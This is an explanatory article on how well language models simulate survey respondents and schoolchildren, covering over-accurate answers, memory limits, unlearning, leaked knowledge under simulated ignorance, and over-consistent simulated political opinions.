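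A faithful simulation also reproduces how often people answer "don't know". Suppose a survey asks 100 people how long a US senator's term is and offers four options. Forty know that it is six years, 20 say they don't know and 40 guess. About ten of the guesses will be right, so about 50 people answer correctly and 30 wrongly. If a simulation gives the same 40 people the knowledge but makes the other 60 guess, about 55 answer correctly and 45 wrongly. On questions about financial literacy and numeracy, simulated respondents described only by demographic facts tend instead to give too many correct answers and too few wrong and "don't know" answers. Basing them on real survey answers brings the proportions closer to the human ones.

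### Estimates that are too accurate

Aher and colleagues documented the problem early on, in the only one of their four experiments that did not reproduce human behaviour. They asked 1,500 simulated participants, who differed only in surname and title, ten general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. The prompt stated that they could not look anything up and should make their best guess if unsure. Five of the questions came from an earlier study of 52 people, whose answers could be used for comparison.

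The table compares people with two of OpenAI's models from that time, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-003. Each cell gives the median answer and, in brackets, the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers. A range of 0 means at least half the participants gave the same number.

| Question | Correct answer | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
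|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, metres per second | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

Most of text-davinci-003's simulated participants also gave the correct melting point of gold and number of chromosomes in a dog. ChatGPT's median answer was exactly right on all ten questions, and GPT-4's was off only for the speeds of sound and light, which it rounded.

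The median human answer for Mars was 365, which suggests that many people fell back on the length of a year on Earth. These simulations missed that mistake, but two older instruction-tuned models gave medians of 365 and 366, with a spread close to the human one. Weaker models did not generally make human mistakes, however. For example, the smallest model's typical simulated participant answered that an adult has ten bones.

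Aher and colleagues suspected that the extra accuracy came from training models to be truthful. The wide spread of davinci's answers fits that explanation, although OpenAI had not published enough about the models to confirm it. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue more generally that training a model as an assistant moves it away from the variety of human writing.

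A surname does little to indicate that a model should simulate someone ignorant, so this experiment mainly shows how models answer by default. Stating a character's age did not produce realistic limits either. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a story about Alice, a five-year-old who estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. In the story, Alice's father has told her that the moon is about 238,900 miles away. She divides this by 60 miles an hour to get 3,982 hours, then converts the result to 166 days. Her father is a plausible source for the distance, but the arithmetic is far beyond a child of that age.

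### Digital twins and famous biases

The Columbia team's digital twins are a harder test, because their prompts contained evidence of what each person could and could not do. The 500 or so earlier answers included 85 to questions about cognitive ability and 48 from experiments on common errors of judgement.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless found that the twins tended to show perfect knowledge in the two studies with factual questions, one of which tested what people know about fees and surcharges. The twins' answers also reflected better intuition about numbers than people's did. The twins were more likely than people to choose what they watched online in order to influence later recommendations.

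Although the twins performed too well overall, the personal information still helped them partly capture which people would do better than others. Correlations between twins and people were higher for outcomes involving cognitive skill than for most other outcomes.

The twins also failed to show two well-known effects on choice that the human participants showed. Suppose a shop sells one camera for £200 and a better one for £400. If it adds a £420 camera that is slightly worse than the £400 one, more people buy the £400 camera because it looks good by comparison. This is the *attraction effect*. If the shop instead adds an excellent camera for £800, the £400 camera again gains buyers, because it is now the middle option. This is the *compromise effect*. Neither addition gives a strictly rational buyer a reason to switch from the £200 camera to the £400 one.

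The *default effect* is people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected for them. The twins showed it strongly in an experiment based on a famous 2003 study of organ donation, but not in a new experiment. Peng and colleagues think this is probably because the model's training data included the published result. In other studies, too, when the academic literature made a clear prediction, the twins tended to behave as predicted.

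Showing a famous bias is weak evidence that a model reasons as people do, because the model may only be repeating published findings. Suppose a model with human-like reasoning would show the bias 90% of the time. If the experiment is famous, a model that only repeats published findings might also show it 90% of the time, so seeing the bias favours neither explanation. In a new experiment, the repeating model might show it only 20% of the time. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of human-like reasoning then rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, if the bias appears, and falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%, if it does not.

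The two default experiments differed in more than their fame, so comparing them cannot prove that the model was repeating what it had read. Aher and colleagues obtained a more favourable result when they changed a famous experiment. In their simulation of Milgram's study, participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner. In the new version, participants woke a drowsy driver by briefly submerging the driver's compartment in water. In each version, 25 of the 100 simulated participants stopped the experiment early. However, the researchers acknowledge that the new scenario still resembles Milgram's, and a model may apply a published result to a similar situation.

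Experts are not good at predicting which biases a twin will show. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to forecast the results of five of the experiments. The effect among people fell within the 95% confidence interval of the forecasts in all five, but the effect among twins fell outside it in three.

### Norwegian fifth-graders

General-knowledge quizzes test both what people know and what they can work out. A reading test separates the two better, because the text contains the information needed to answer. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used a reading test to examine whether models can imitate children who are still learning to read well.

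Balog and Bakken's data contain 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils chose from 156 short texts and answered multiple-choice, true-or-false and tick-box questions about them. Balog and Bakken split the pupils into two halves, keeping each school class together. The average score, meaning the share of questions answered correctly, was 0.687 in one half and 0.661 in the other, so the human baseline for the gap in average score is 0.026.

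They then simulated each of the 1,198 pupils in the half that averaged 0.687, using the same texts and questions. They prompted the model to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader and told it that the pupil might sometimes be wrong.

| Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Real pupils | 0.687 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.956 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.958 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.966 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.972 |
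| GPT-5.4 | 0.974 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.985 |
| Random guessing | 0.378 |

Real pupils got almost a third of the questions wrong, while Gemini-3.7-Flash got only 1.5% wrong. OpenAI's and Google's stronger models both scored higher than their weaker ones, so greater ability made them worse at imitating pupils. Balog and Bakken also prompted two of the models in Norwegian, but the models' scores barely changed.

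Random guessing produced a more realistic distribution of scores than any of the models, even though its average score was further from the real pupils' average. Scores from guessing varied, and the luckier guessers did as well as weak readers. Nearly all the simulated pupils had almost perfect scores.

### A simulator with a limited memory

Balog and Bakken's remedy restricts the information the model can use when it answers. It has two steps:

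1. The model receives the text and writes down at most four facts that it expects to be relevant to the questions. The prompt explains that a young reader can remember only a few things, and it forbids the model to answer anything yet.
2. The software removes the text. The model then receives only its notes and a question, and answers as a typical fifth-grader would.

One of the texts, for example, describes unusual New Year traditions. One question about it is what colour of underwear people in Brazil should wear to wish for love, and the options are yellow, red and green. If a model's four notes are about other countries, it has to guess or rely on what it learned in training.

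The limit of four comes from psychologists' estimates of how many items an adult can hold in mind at once. Balog and Bakken did not adjust it to fit the pupils' scores. They also tested a version that imitates a pupil scanning the text for an answer. In this version, the model gets the question before it takes notes and may keep only two facts.

The next table gives two measures for four of the six models. The gap is the difference between the average scores of real and simulated pupils. The difficulty match is the correlation, across questions, between the proportions of real and simulated pupils who answered correctly. It shows whether the same questions are hard for both groups.

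| Model | Gap, ordinary prompt | Gap, four facts | Gap, two facts | Difficulty match, ordinary prompt | Difficulty match, four facts | Difficulty match, two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.279 | 0.037 | 0.238 | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.455 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.285 | 0.031 | 0.238 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.454 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.287 | 0.129 | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.224 | 0.397 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.298 | 0.091 | 0.281 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.285 |

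The four-fact limit greatly improved the average scores. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gap fell from 0.279 to 0.037, not far above the human baseline of 0.026. The distribution of scores also became much more realistic for every model.

But the simulated pupils still did not miss the same questions as real pupils. The difficulty match between two halves of the real pupils was 0.895, while Llama-3.3-70B with four facts reached only 0.301. Random guessing did better, at 0.409, probably because guesses succeed more often on true-or-false questions than on tick-box questions, which real pupils also found much harder. A test designer could therefore learn more about a question's difficulty from its format than from these simulated pupils.

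The two-fact version was better at identifying hard questions, particularly those that asked pupils to interpret or judge a text, where Llama-3.3-70B's difficulty match was 0.556. This version's overall scores were still far too high, because a model given the question can usually pick out the facts it needs. Adjusting the memory limit did not fix both the difficulty match and the scores. When Balog and Bakken allowed more than four facts in the version without the question, the difficulty match stayed level or improved, but the scores rose further above the pupils'.

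The method also leaves out much of what makes reading hard for children. A capable model chooses the notes and writes them accurately, whereas a child may remember an irrelevant detail or misunderstand the main point. The simulated pupils don't get tired or bored. They are also all the same typical fifth-grader, with the same reading ability, so their scores differ only because of chance and the texts they received.

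### The right number of mistakes on the wrong questions

A researcher can easily make a simulation's average score match the real one. Suppose that 100 real pupils answer four questions, with the results below, and average 70%. A model simulates 100 pupils and answers every question correctly for each of them. To match the real average, the researcher changes a random 30% of the model's answers to wrong ones.

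| Question | Real pupils who answer wrongly | Simulated pupils who answer wrongly, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A, very easy | 5 | 30 |
| B, easy | 15 | 30 |
| C, hard | 40 | 30 |
| D, very hard | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

The simulation makes the right total number of mistakes, but it makes six times as many as it should on question A and half as many on question D. A teacher who used it to decide what to explain again would see no difference between the four questions.

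Balog and Bakken tried this with two models, changing about 29% of Llama-3.3-70B's correct answers. The gap in average score fell to 0.001 for both models. The rank correlation between real and simulated difficulty, which compares only the order of the questions, fell to 0.065 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.090 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. The ordinary correlation fell less, to 0.216 and 0.266, so simulated difficulty still matched real difficulty somewhat.

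Random changes also brought the distribution of scores almost as close to the real pupils' as the four-fact memory did. The memory limit therefore helps mainly in matching which questions real pupils miss, and that improvement was modest. With four facts, the rank correlation was about 0.30 for both models, compared with 0.845 between the two halves of real pupils.

Directly asking the models to act as a weaker pupil gave unpredictable results. Balog and Bakken told them to imitate a below-average reader who gets 65% to 70% of answers right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder questions. Llama-3.3-70B's scores hardly changed. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite followed the instruction fairly well, and the gap fell from 0.285 to 0.073. Its difficulty match rose to 0.340, slightly higher than with the four-fact memory.

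In another test, the model wrote down 12 facts and the software kept four at random. This worked about as well as letting the model choose the four, so the memory limit lowers scores mostly by restricting how much the model can use, and does not depend on the model predicting what a child would remember.

### Making a model know less

Researchers have tried to give models specific false beliefs, which a memory limit cannot produce, by training them on the mistakes themselves. Balog and Bakken cite Sonkar and colleagues (2024), who trained models to reproduce common algebra errors made by secondary-school pupils. A pupil who believes that (a + b)² equals a² + b², for example, will calculate (3 + 4)² as 25 instead of 49, and will make the same mistake with other numbers. A simulated pupil that made such an error consistently would give a human or AI tutor something to diagnose and correct.

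The drawback is that someone has to identify the misconceptions first. Lu and Wang (2024) avoided the extra training by describing in the prompt which concepts each simulated pupil had mastered, but someone has to write those descriptions too. Balog and Bakken had no such information about the pupils who took their reading test, so they limited memory instead.

*Unlearning* does the opposite by training a model to lose information it already has. Dalloul and Pfeifer (2026) applied it to household surveys about inflation in *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, which Pfeifer summarises in *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026). In an American survey from 2020, the median household expected prices to rise by about 3% over the next year, but individual answers ranged from roughly −25% to 27%. A Llama-3 model's median was within a percentage point of the survey's,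 but 95% of its simulated households answered within a two-point range.

The researchers suspected that the model was repeating official inflation figures and survey results from its training data. The range of answers did not widen when they gave the model detailed personas, told it that it knew nothing after June 2018, or told it not to look up statistics.

They therefore retrained a small Llama model in two ways to make it less likely to produce the official inflation figures and published survey averages. Ordinary training makes a given text more probable, and *gradient ascent* reverses this. *Negative preference optimisation* treats the figures as unwanted answers and lowers their probability relative to the original model, while limiting how strongly each one can affect training. In both cases, the researchers also trained the model normally on survey answers from individual households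 to preserve its other abilities.

| | Answers equal to the most common one | Answers more than 3 points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 0% |
| After gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| After negative preference optimisation | 37% | 43% |
| Real households | not reported | 44% |

Both methods produced a much more realistic spread of answers, but forgetting may not be the only reason, because the models were also trained on individual households' answers, which vary widely.

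The wider spread did not make the simulated households resemble particular kinds of people. After gradient ascent, simulated graduates and high earners had the highest expectations, the reverse of the human pattern. After negative preference optimisation, expectations barely differed between demographic groups.

The two methods also differed when Dalloul and Pfeifer used 30,000 personas to simulate an experiment in which people state their expectations, read a piece of economic information and then answer again. With the original model, the answers changed by almost the same amount whatever the simulated people read, and negative preference optimisation did not help. After gradient ascent, different information had different effects. In the largest group, 80% of the simulated people, news about past inflation or the central bank's plans lowered expectations by roughly as much as it did among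 real people. Two models with almost the same share of distant answers can therefore respond very differently to news.

A simpler way to keep a model from knowing about an event is to use one whose training data ended before it happened. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, did this for the Bank of England with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in British inflation. They gave the model information about prices and compared its answers with those of British households around the peak in late 2022. The first version of the paper, *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), reports that the model matched the overall distribution of answers quite well once the researchers tuned its temperature. Like people, it also reacted too strongly to the most noticeable price changes.

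With this method, the model cannot have read about the surge, whereas a model told to ignore later events could have. The match in spread is less impressive because it depended on tuning the temperature. A cut-off date also removes the same events for every simulated person and leaves them all with whatever the model learned about economics before that date.

Rillo, of Yale University, found that stable differences between people accounted for most of the variation in Americans' answers about inflation. When language models simulated these answers, the survey date accounted for most of the variation, as if everyone had read the same news and drawn the same conclusion.

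## Knowledge that shapes answers despite claimed ignorance

A researcher can easily catch a simulated school-leaver who gives the exact melting point of aluminium by looking up the right answer. Most survey questions have no right answer. A person could reasonably rate the safety of a cleaning product as 3 or 6 out of 7, but the rating still depends on what they know. Someone who has read that the product burns skin will probably rate it lower than someone who sees only an unfamiliar name on a bottle. If a model trained on text about the burns plays a person who hasn't heard of them, it may answer 3 because of that text, and a researcher couldn't tell from the rating alone because an uninformed person might also answer 3.

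Real people's opinions also depend on what they know. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) used American election surveys to estimate what the public would say if everyone were well informed. He concluded that low and uneven political knowledge often makes surveys misrepresent the mix of voices in a society. Sturgis (2003) found that political awareness strongly affected individual preferences, but that these effects largely cancelled out across respondents, so collective opinion shifted substantially on only a minority of issues. A simulated public that knows too much could therefore misstate many individuals' opinions and still get the average roughly right.

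### What a simulated person admits to knowing

The same model produces both the simulated person's claim not to have heard of a product and their rating of the product's safety. It can follow an instruction to be ignorant when asked whether the person knows the product, and still draw on what it knows when asked how safe the product is. The denial therefore does not show that the rating was unaffected by the model's knowledge.

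In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) used factual questions to measure how often models answer questions about people their characters claim not to know. For example, a model playing Shakespeare is asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate run, it is asked who taught her to play and must choose from four teachers and "I cannot answer that question". On questions about people from outside a character's world, GPT-5.5 denied knowing the person in one run but answered the question in the other 88% of the time. About four fifths of those answers were correct.

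GPT-4o contradicted itself almost as often, in 78% of cases, but only about a tenth of those answers were correct, fewer than the quarter expected from picking one of the four teachers at random. GPT-4o's main problem was therefore failing to decline to answer, and the contradiction alone is weak evidence that knowledge leaked into its answers.

A model's answers can also draw on knowledge that its written reasoning doesn't mention. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to forecast events using only what people knew before 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably read about the outcomes. Others happened afterwards, so the models really didn't know the outcomes. The instruction should have made the forecasts equally good for both groups, but 52% of the gap between them remained, even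 though about 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Models trained specifically to reason referred to later events slightly less often but had larger gaps.

The later events might have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that neither model's training data could have covered.

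People can also hide their knowledge from an observer. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they had not seen it. The Battleship players took about 16 guesses, as they did in real games. Other participants could not spot the pretence, but it could be detected statistically, partly because the pretenders' guesses were less sensible than genuine ones.

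### Pairing real items with invented ones

Li and colleagues could detect leaked knowledge because forecasts turn out right or wrong. Ratings do not, so Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, compared ratings of real things with ratings of things they had made up. Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers chose obscure but real items in six areas, including food additives, household chemicals and brands. Before collecting any ratings, they classed the documented facts about each item as favourable or unfavourable.
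2. They used a language model and a program that generates nonsense words to invent a "twin" with a similar name for each item. The twin of psyllium husk, a plant fibre sold as a food supplement, was "Psyllyer humb". They threw out 697 of 1,158 candidate names because at least one of the models under test claimed to recognise them.
3. They wrote personas of people who know little about the area, and added a sentence saying that the person had never heard of the item.
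4. Playing each persona, the models rated the real item and its twin from 1 to 7. The researchers then subtracted the twin's rating from the real item's.

If a model simulated ignorance perfectly, and the two names were equally suggestive, the difference would average zero.

In a separate test with 24 real items, two models each answered 96 direct questions about whether the simulated person knew the item. None of the answers was yes, in line with the instructions. But in the main experiment, which used five models from OpenAI and Google, the 88 favourable real items scored on average 0.32 points higher than their twins (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). The average difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 between models, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their twins.

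The effect, a third of a point, is small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between favourable and unfavourable items when the models played experts and used the knowledge openly. But it could still change the result of a product test, where the leading options often score close together.

The sentence about never having heard of the item may have helped a little. Without it, the simulated people claimed to recognise 14% of the favourable items. After Lee and colleagues excluded those cases, the difference was 0.39 points when the question about knowing the item came before the rating, and 0.47 when it came after.

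### Separating familiarity from facts

A real name could raise a rating just by seeming familiar, or the model could be using specific facts about the item. Unfavourable items help to separate these explanations, because familiarity should raise their ratings while the facts lower them. Lee and colleagues write the effect of familiarity as $F$ and the effect of the facts as $S$:

$$d_{\text{favourable}} = F + S \qquad d_{\text{unfavourable}} = F - S$$

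Here $d$ is the real item's rating minus its twin's. For household chemicals, $d$ was +0.285 for favourable items and −0.565 for unfavourable ones. Adding the two equations and halving the result gives $F$ = (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140. Subtracting them and halving gives $S$ = (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = 0.425. By this calculation, the facts moved the ratings about three times as much as familiarity did.

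The negative value for familiarity is odd, since a familiar name should if anything seem safer. It may come from the assumption that good and bad facts have equally strong effects. The same differences, +0.285 and −0.565, would result if familiarity added 0.1 points, good facts added 0.185 and bad facts subtracted 0.665. The data are consistent with both versions, but in both, the simulated people rated hazardous chemicals as if they knew something about the hazard.

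| Area | Favourable items | Unfavourable items | $F$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.077 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.072 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 | +0.148 | −0.096 |

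For brands, by contrast, real companies with bad records scored 0.631 points higher than invented companies. This may be because the models answered a different question. For household chemicals, they rated how safe a product was to use around the home, which is directly about the hazard. For brands, they rated how likely the person was to buy from the company, and a name that sounds like a real company may affect that more than the company's record does.

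These opposite effects almost disappear in the overall average. The 32 unfavourable chemicals and additives averaged −0.359, the 32 unfavourable brands and organisations averaged +0.438, and the other 26 items averaged about +0.17. Together they give

$$\frac{32 \times (-0.359) + 32 \times 0.438 + 26 \times 0.17}{90} \approx 0.08$$

This figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a researcher who saw only it might conclude that unfavourable facts do not leak. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend adding invented items to simulated surveys and checking each type of question separately. However, they grouped the areas by question type only after seeing the overall average, and each area had its own items as well as its own question, so something other than the wording may have reversed the effect.

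### Suggestive names and the missing human comparison

The differences measure leaked knowledge only if a real name and its twin suggest the same things to someone who knows neither. This is doubtful even for the study's example. A person who has never heard of psyllium husk can tell from "husk" that it comes from a plant but can infer nothing from "humb", so they might reasonably rate the real product higher.

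Invented names can also suggest that something is good or bad. With no persona, the models rated the invented twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than those of unfavourable items. Subtracting the twin's rating removes such hints only to the extent that the real name contains them too. Discarding every name that a model claimed to recognise may also have left the stranger ones. Lee and colleagues sorted the remaining twins into four groups by how plausible they looked. Favourable real items scored higher in all four, by 0.29 to 0.70 points, so strange names are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

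It is hard to predict how people would react to these names. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, asked 20 students to rate invented food additives for harm on a seven-point scale. Names that were hard to pronounce, such as Hnegripitrom, averaged 4.12, and easier ones, such as Magnalroxate, averaged 3.70. That gap is larger than the main effect in Lee and colleagues' study, and it came from names alone. But *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* could not reproduce the effect with a new set of names, except when the hard names were also longer. Lee and colleagues used only one twin for each real item, so their results could also depend on the particular names.

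People readily form opinions of things that do not exist. For *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (2023), Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues asked 1,288 adults in Germany about six invented organisations. When the survey had no "don't know" button, 69% had a positive opinion of the "Environmental Court" and 17% a negative one. For the "German Nuclear Forum", 33% had a positive opinion and 33% a negative one. Only 40% had any opinion of the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name reveals almost nothing about it, and this fell to 7% when the survey offered a "don't know" button. Lee and colleagues' models had to give a number, so a fair comparison would require people to give one too.

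Lee and colleagues show that telling a model to be ignorant does not make it treat real and invented items alike. They did not collect ratings from people who had never heard of the items, so how far the model's ratings are from those of real people is unknown. If such people also rated the favourable real items 0.32 points above their invented twins, the names would explain the whole difference and the simulation would be right on average. If they rated both equally, the full 0.32 points would be error.

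### Characters who understand too much

Researchers can test for a leak more directly when the hidden knowledge is in the prompt, because they can change it. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) did this with game-style characters. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said. The model's prompt contains the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks. In a faithful reply, the character would say they did not understand.

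Each scene has a second version with a different object and place. Zhang measures *net use*, the percentage of replies that mention the fact from their own version minus the percentage that mention the fact from the other version. If 75 of 100 replies mention the mirror or the warehouse and 5 mention the other object or place, net use is 70 percentage points. The subtraction cancels out lucky guesses, because a model that is only guessing should mention both versions' facts equally often. Both facts are equally ordinary, so this comparison is cleaner than one between a real name and an invented one.

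Across 288 scenes and 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for English speech that the prompt marked as inaudible to the character. When Zhang asked the models separately whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of scenes. Net use was 68 points in the scenes where they had answered correctly, so misreading the prompt does not explain the error.

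The characters also acted on facts they could not know. When four of the models had to choose which of two places a character would search, changing the fact hidden from the character shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points. In tests of AI agents, the same fault could lead a simulated customer to reveal details too early.

Zhang suggests that the cause is fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader, so models may continue a scene as an all-knowing author would. As evidence, asking a model to write the character's line as the scene's author produced nearly as much net use as asking it to play the character.

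Several changes to the prompt reduced the error. Stating that the character did not speak the language lowered net use by 33 points. Adding a few examples lowered it by 40 points in the four models on which Zhang tried this. If those models started near the average of 67, more than a quarter of their replies would still have used the hidden fact.

Most of the leading commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point in the main conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at or below 9. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 when the prompt only listed the character's languages, but 3 when it reasoned for longer. But good results could depend on details of the prompt. In a different version of the test for unheard speech, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the instructions, character description, scene layout and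 question together. The open-weight Gemma-4-31B rose from 0 to 62 when only the scene layout changed.

The most reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could perceive, for example that two people were speaking Spanish. This reduced net use to zero, and characters still reported what they were allowed to know. The remedy does not help with facts the model learned in training, such as those about psyllium husk, because nobody can remove them for each persona. Kang and colleagues are exploring a second model that would estimate how likely the simulated person is to know a given fact. If the person probably would not know it, the first model would answer again without it. The second model could catch a character who mentions the mirror in the warehouse, but nobody can tell from a rating of 5 out of 7 which facts went into it.

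## Inconsistency over time and across issues

Consistency over time is separate from consistency across issues, so a simulated person can have too little of one and too much of the other. Suppose a Democrat called Tom rates his views on three issues from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal) in March and again in April, and a model simulates him both times.

| Issue | Real Tom, March | Real Tom, April | Simulated Tom, March | Simulated Tom, April |
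|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on high earners | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Immigration | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Climate policy | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Real Tom is liberal on taxes and conservative on immigration, and his answers move by only 0.3 points on average between the two months. Simulated Tom is liberal on every issue, yet his answers move by 1.7 points. The simulation is therefore too erratic over time and too consistent across issues, and a researcher who compared only the months or only the issues would find just one of these faults.

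Lauderdale and co-authors divide the variation in people's political answers into three parts. *Ideology* is the part that a person's views on other issues predict. *Idiosyncrasy* is the part that those views don't predict but that stays the same when the person is asked again, such as Tom's view of immigration. *Instability* is the part that changes when the person is asked again. Simulated Tom's answers show plenty of ideology and instability but no idiosyncrasy.

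### Why people's answers change

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how consistent real people are. Converse (1964) argued in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* that politicians' opinions show far more constraint than the public's. A legislator who insists on tax cuts and balanced budgets will usually also oppose expanding welfare. But American adults who wanted the government to expand welfare services tended to be keener on cutting taxes than those who didn't.

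Converse argued that very few people work out a political outlook for themselves. Others learn one as a package of opinions that go together, but people who hear little about politics never learn the package. A language model's training text contains such packages many times, which may be why the model attributes them even to simulated people who would never have learned them.

Converse also found only weak correlations between the answers the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion on the issues and answered more or less at random. If he was right, a faithful simulator should include some people with steady opinions and many whose answers vary more or less randomly each time they are asked.

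Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, put much of the instability down to imprecise questions instead. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, supported this view by averaging several questions on the same subject. If the noise in each answer is independent, averaging *k* questions divides the noise variance by *k*:

$$\text{reliability of the average} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)/k}$$

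Suppose lasting differences between people have a variance of 1 and the noise in each answer has a variance of 1.5. A single question then has a reliability of 1/2.5, or 0.4, which can suggest that the public has no real opinions. Averaging six questions cuts the noise variance to 0.25 and raises the reliability to 1/1.25, or 0.8. On this view, a faithfully simulated person's answers to a single question vary, but their average across several questions is stable. Averaging is better at revealing a general outlook than an opinion on a particular policy, because it also reduces the influence of what is specific to each question.

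Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) replied that the opinions themselves often change. They found that people who know which side each party takes on an issue have much steadier opinions about it. If they are right, simulated opinions should drift, so that answers a week apart agree more closely than answers two years apart. Repeated runs of one prompt cannot produce this drift, because every run starts from the same text. Adding a date to the prompt may not help either. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave digital twins different dates and news from the COVID-19 pandemic, and for most models the answers' accuracy hardly changed.

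The American public may also have become more consistent since Converse wrote. *Static stability and evolving constraint* compared panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. After accounting for measurement error, it found that preferences were surprisingly stable in all three periods and became more ideological over time. This was true of people with either low or high political sophistication. A simulator that copied Converse's description would therefore probably portray today's Americans as less consistent than they are.

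Applying American ideology to every country would be just as wrong. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) measured the correlation between people's social and economic views within each of 96 countries and found a median of 0.01. In most countries, socially liberal people are about as likely as anyone else to be economically left-wing.

People can change their answers within minutes. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate* reports that Libby Jenke and Gary King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with unrelated questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. Improving the questions made no significant difference, which suggests that imprecise wording is not the main cause.

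Jenke and King think human choice is partly random. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better candidate for them, then had them choose between A and B four times. Choosing A every time gives the best odds, but 45% did not. On this account, a simulated person should change its answers more often on difficult questions, as real people do. Real people almost never changed their answer about their gender, but more than half changed their answer to a complicated question about environmental regulation.

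### Opinions that fit together too well

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured both kinds of consistency in the same simulations. They used three American surveys:

- In a policy survey, 622 online workers answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Most answered them again ten days later.
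- In the 2024 General Social Survey, 856 people answered 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, guns, abortion and free speech.
- In a spending survey, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas, and most took part in a follow-up.

The persona prompts gave each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The researchers tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, on all three surveys and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on the policy survey. The table shows the results as multiples of the human figures, so 1 is a perfect match. The first column of figures compares the average strength of the correlations, positive or negative, between questions from different areas.

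| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated issues | Gap between the parties | Spread within each party | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, policy | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma, policy | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
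| Gemma, spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
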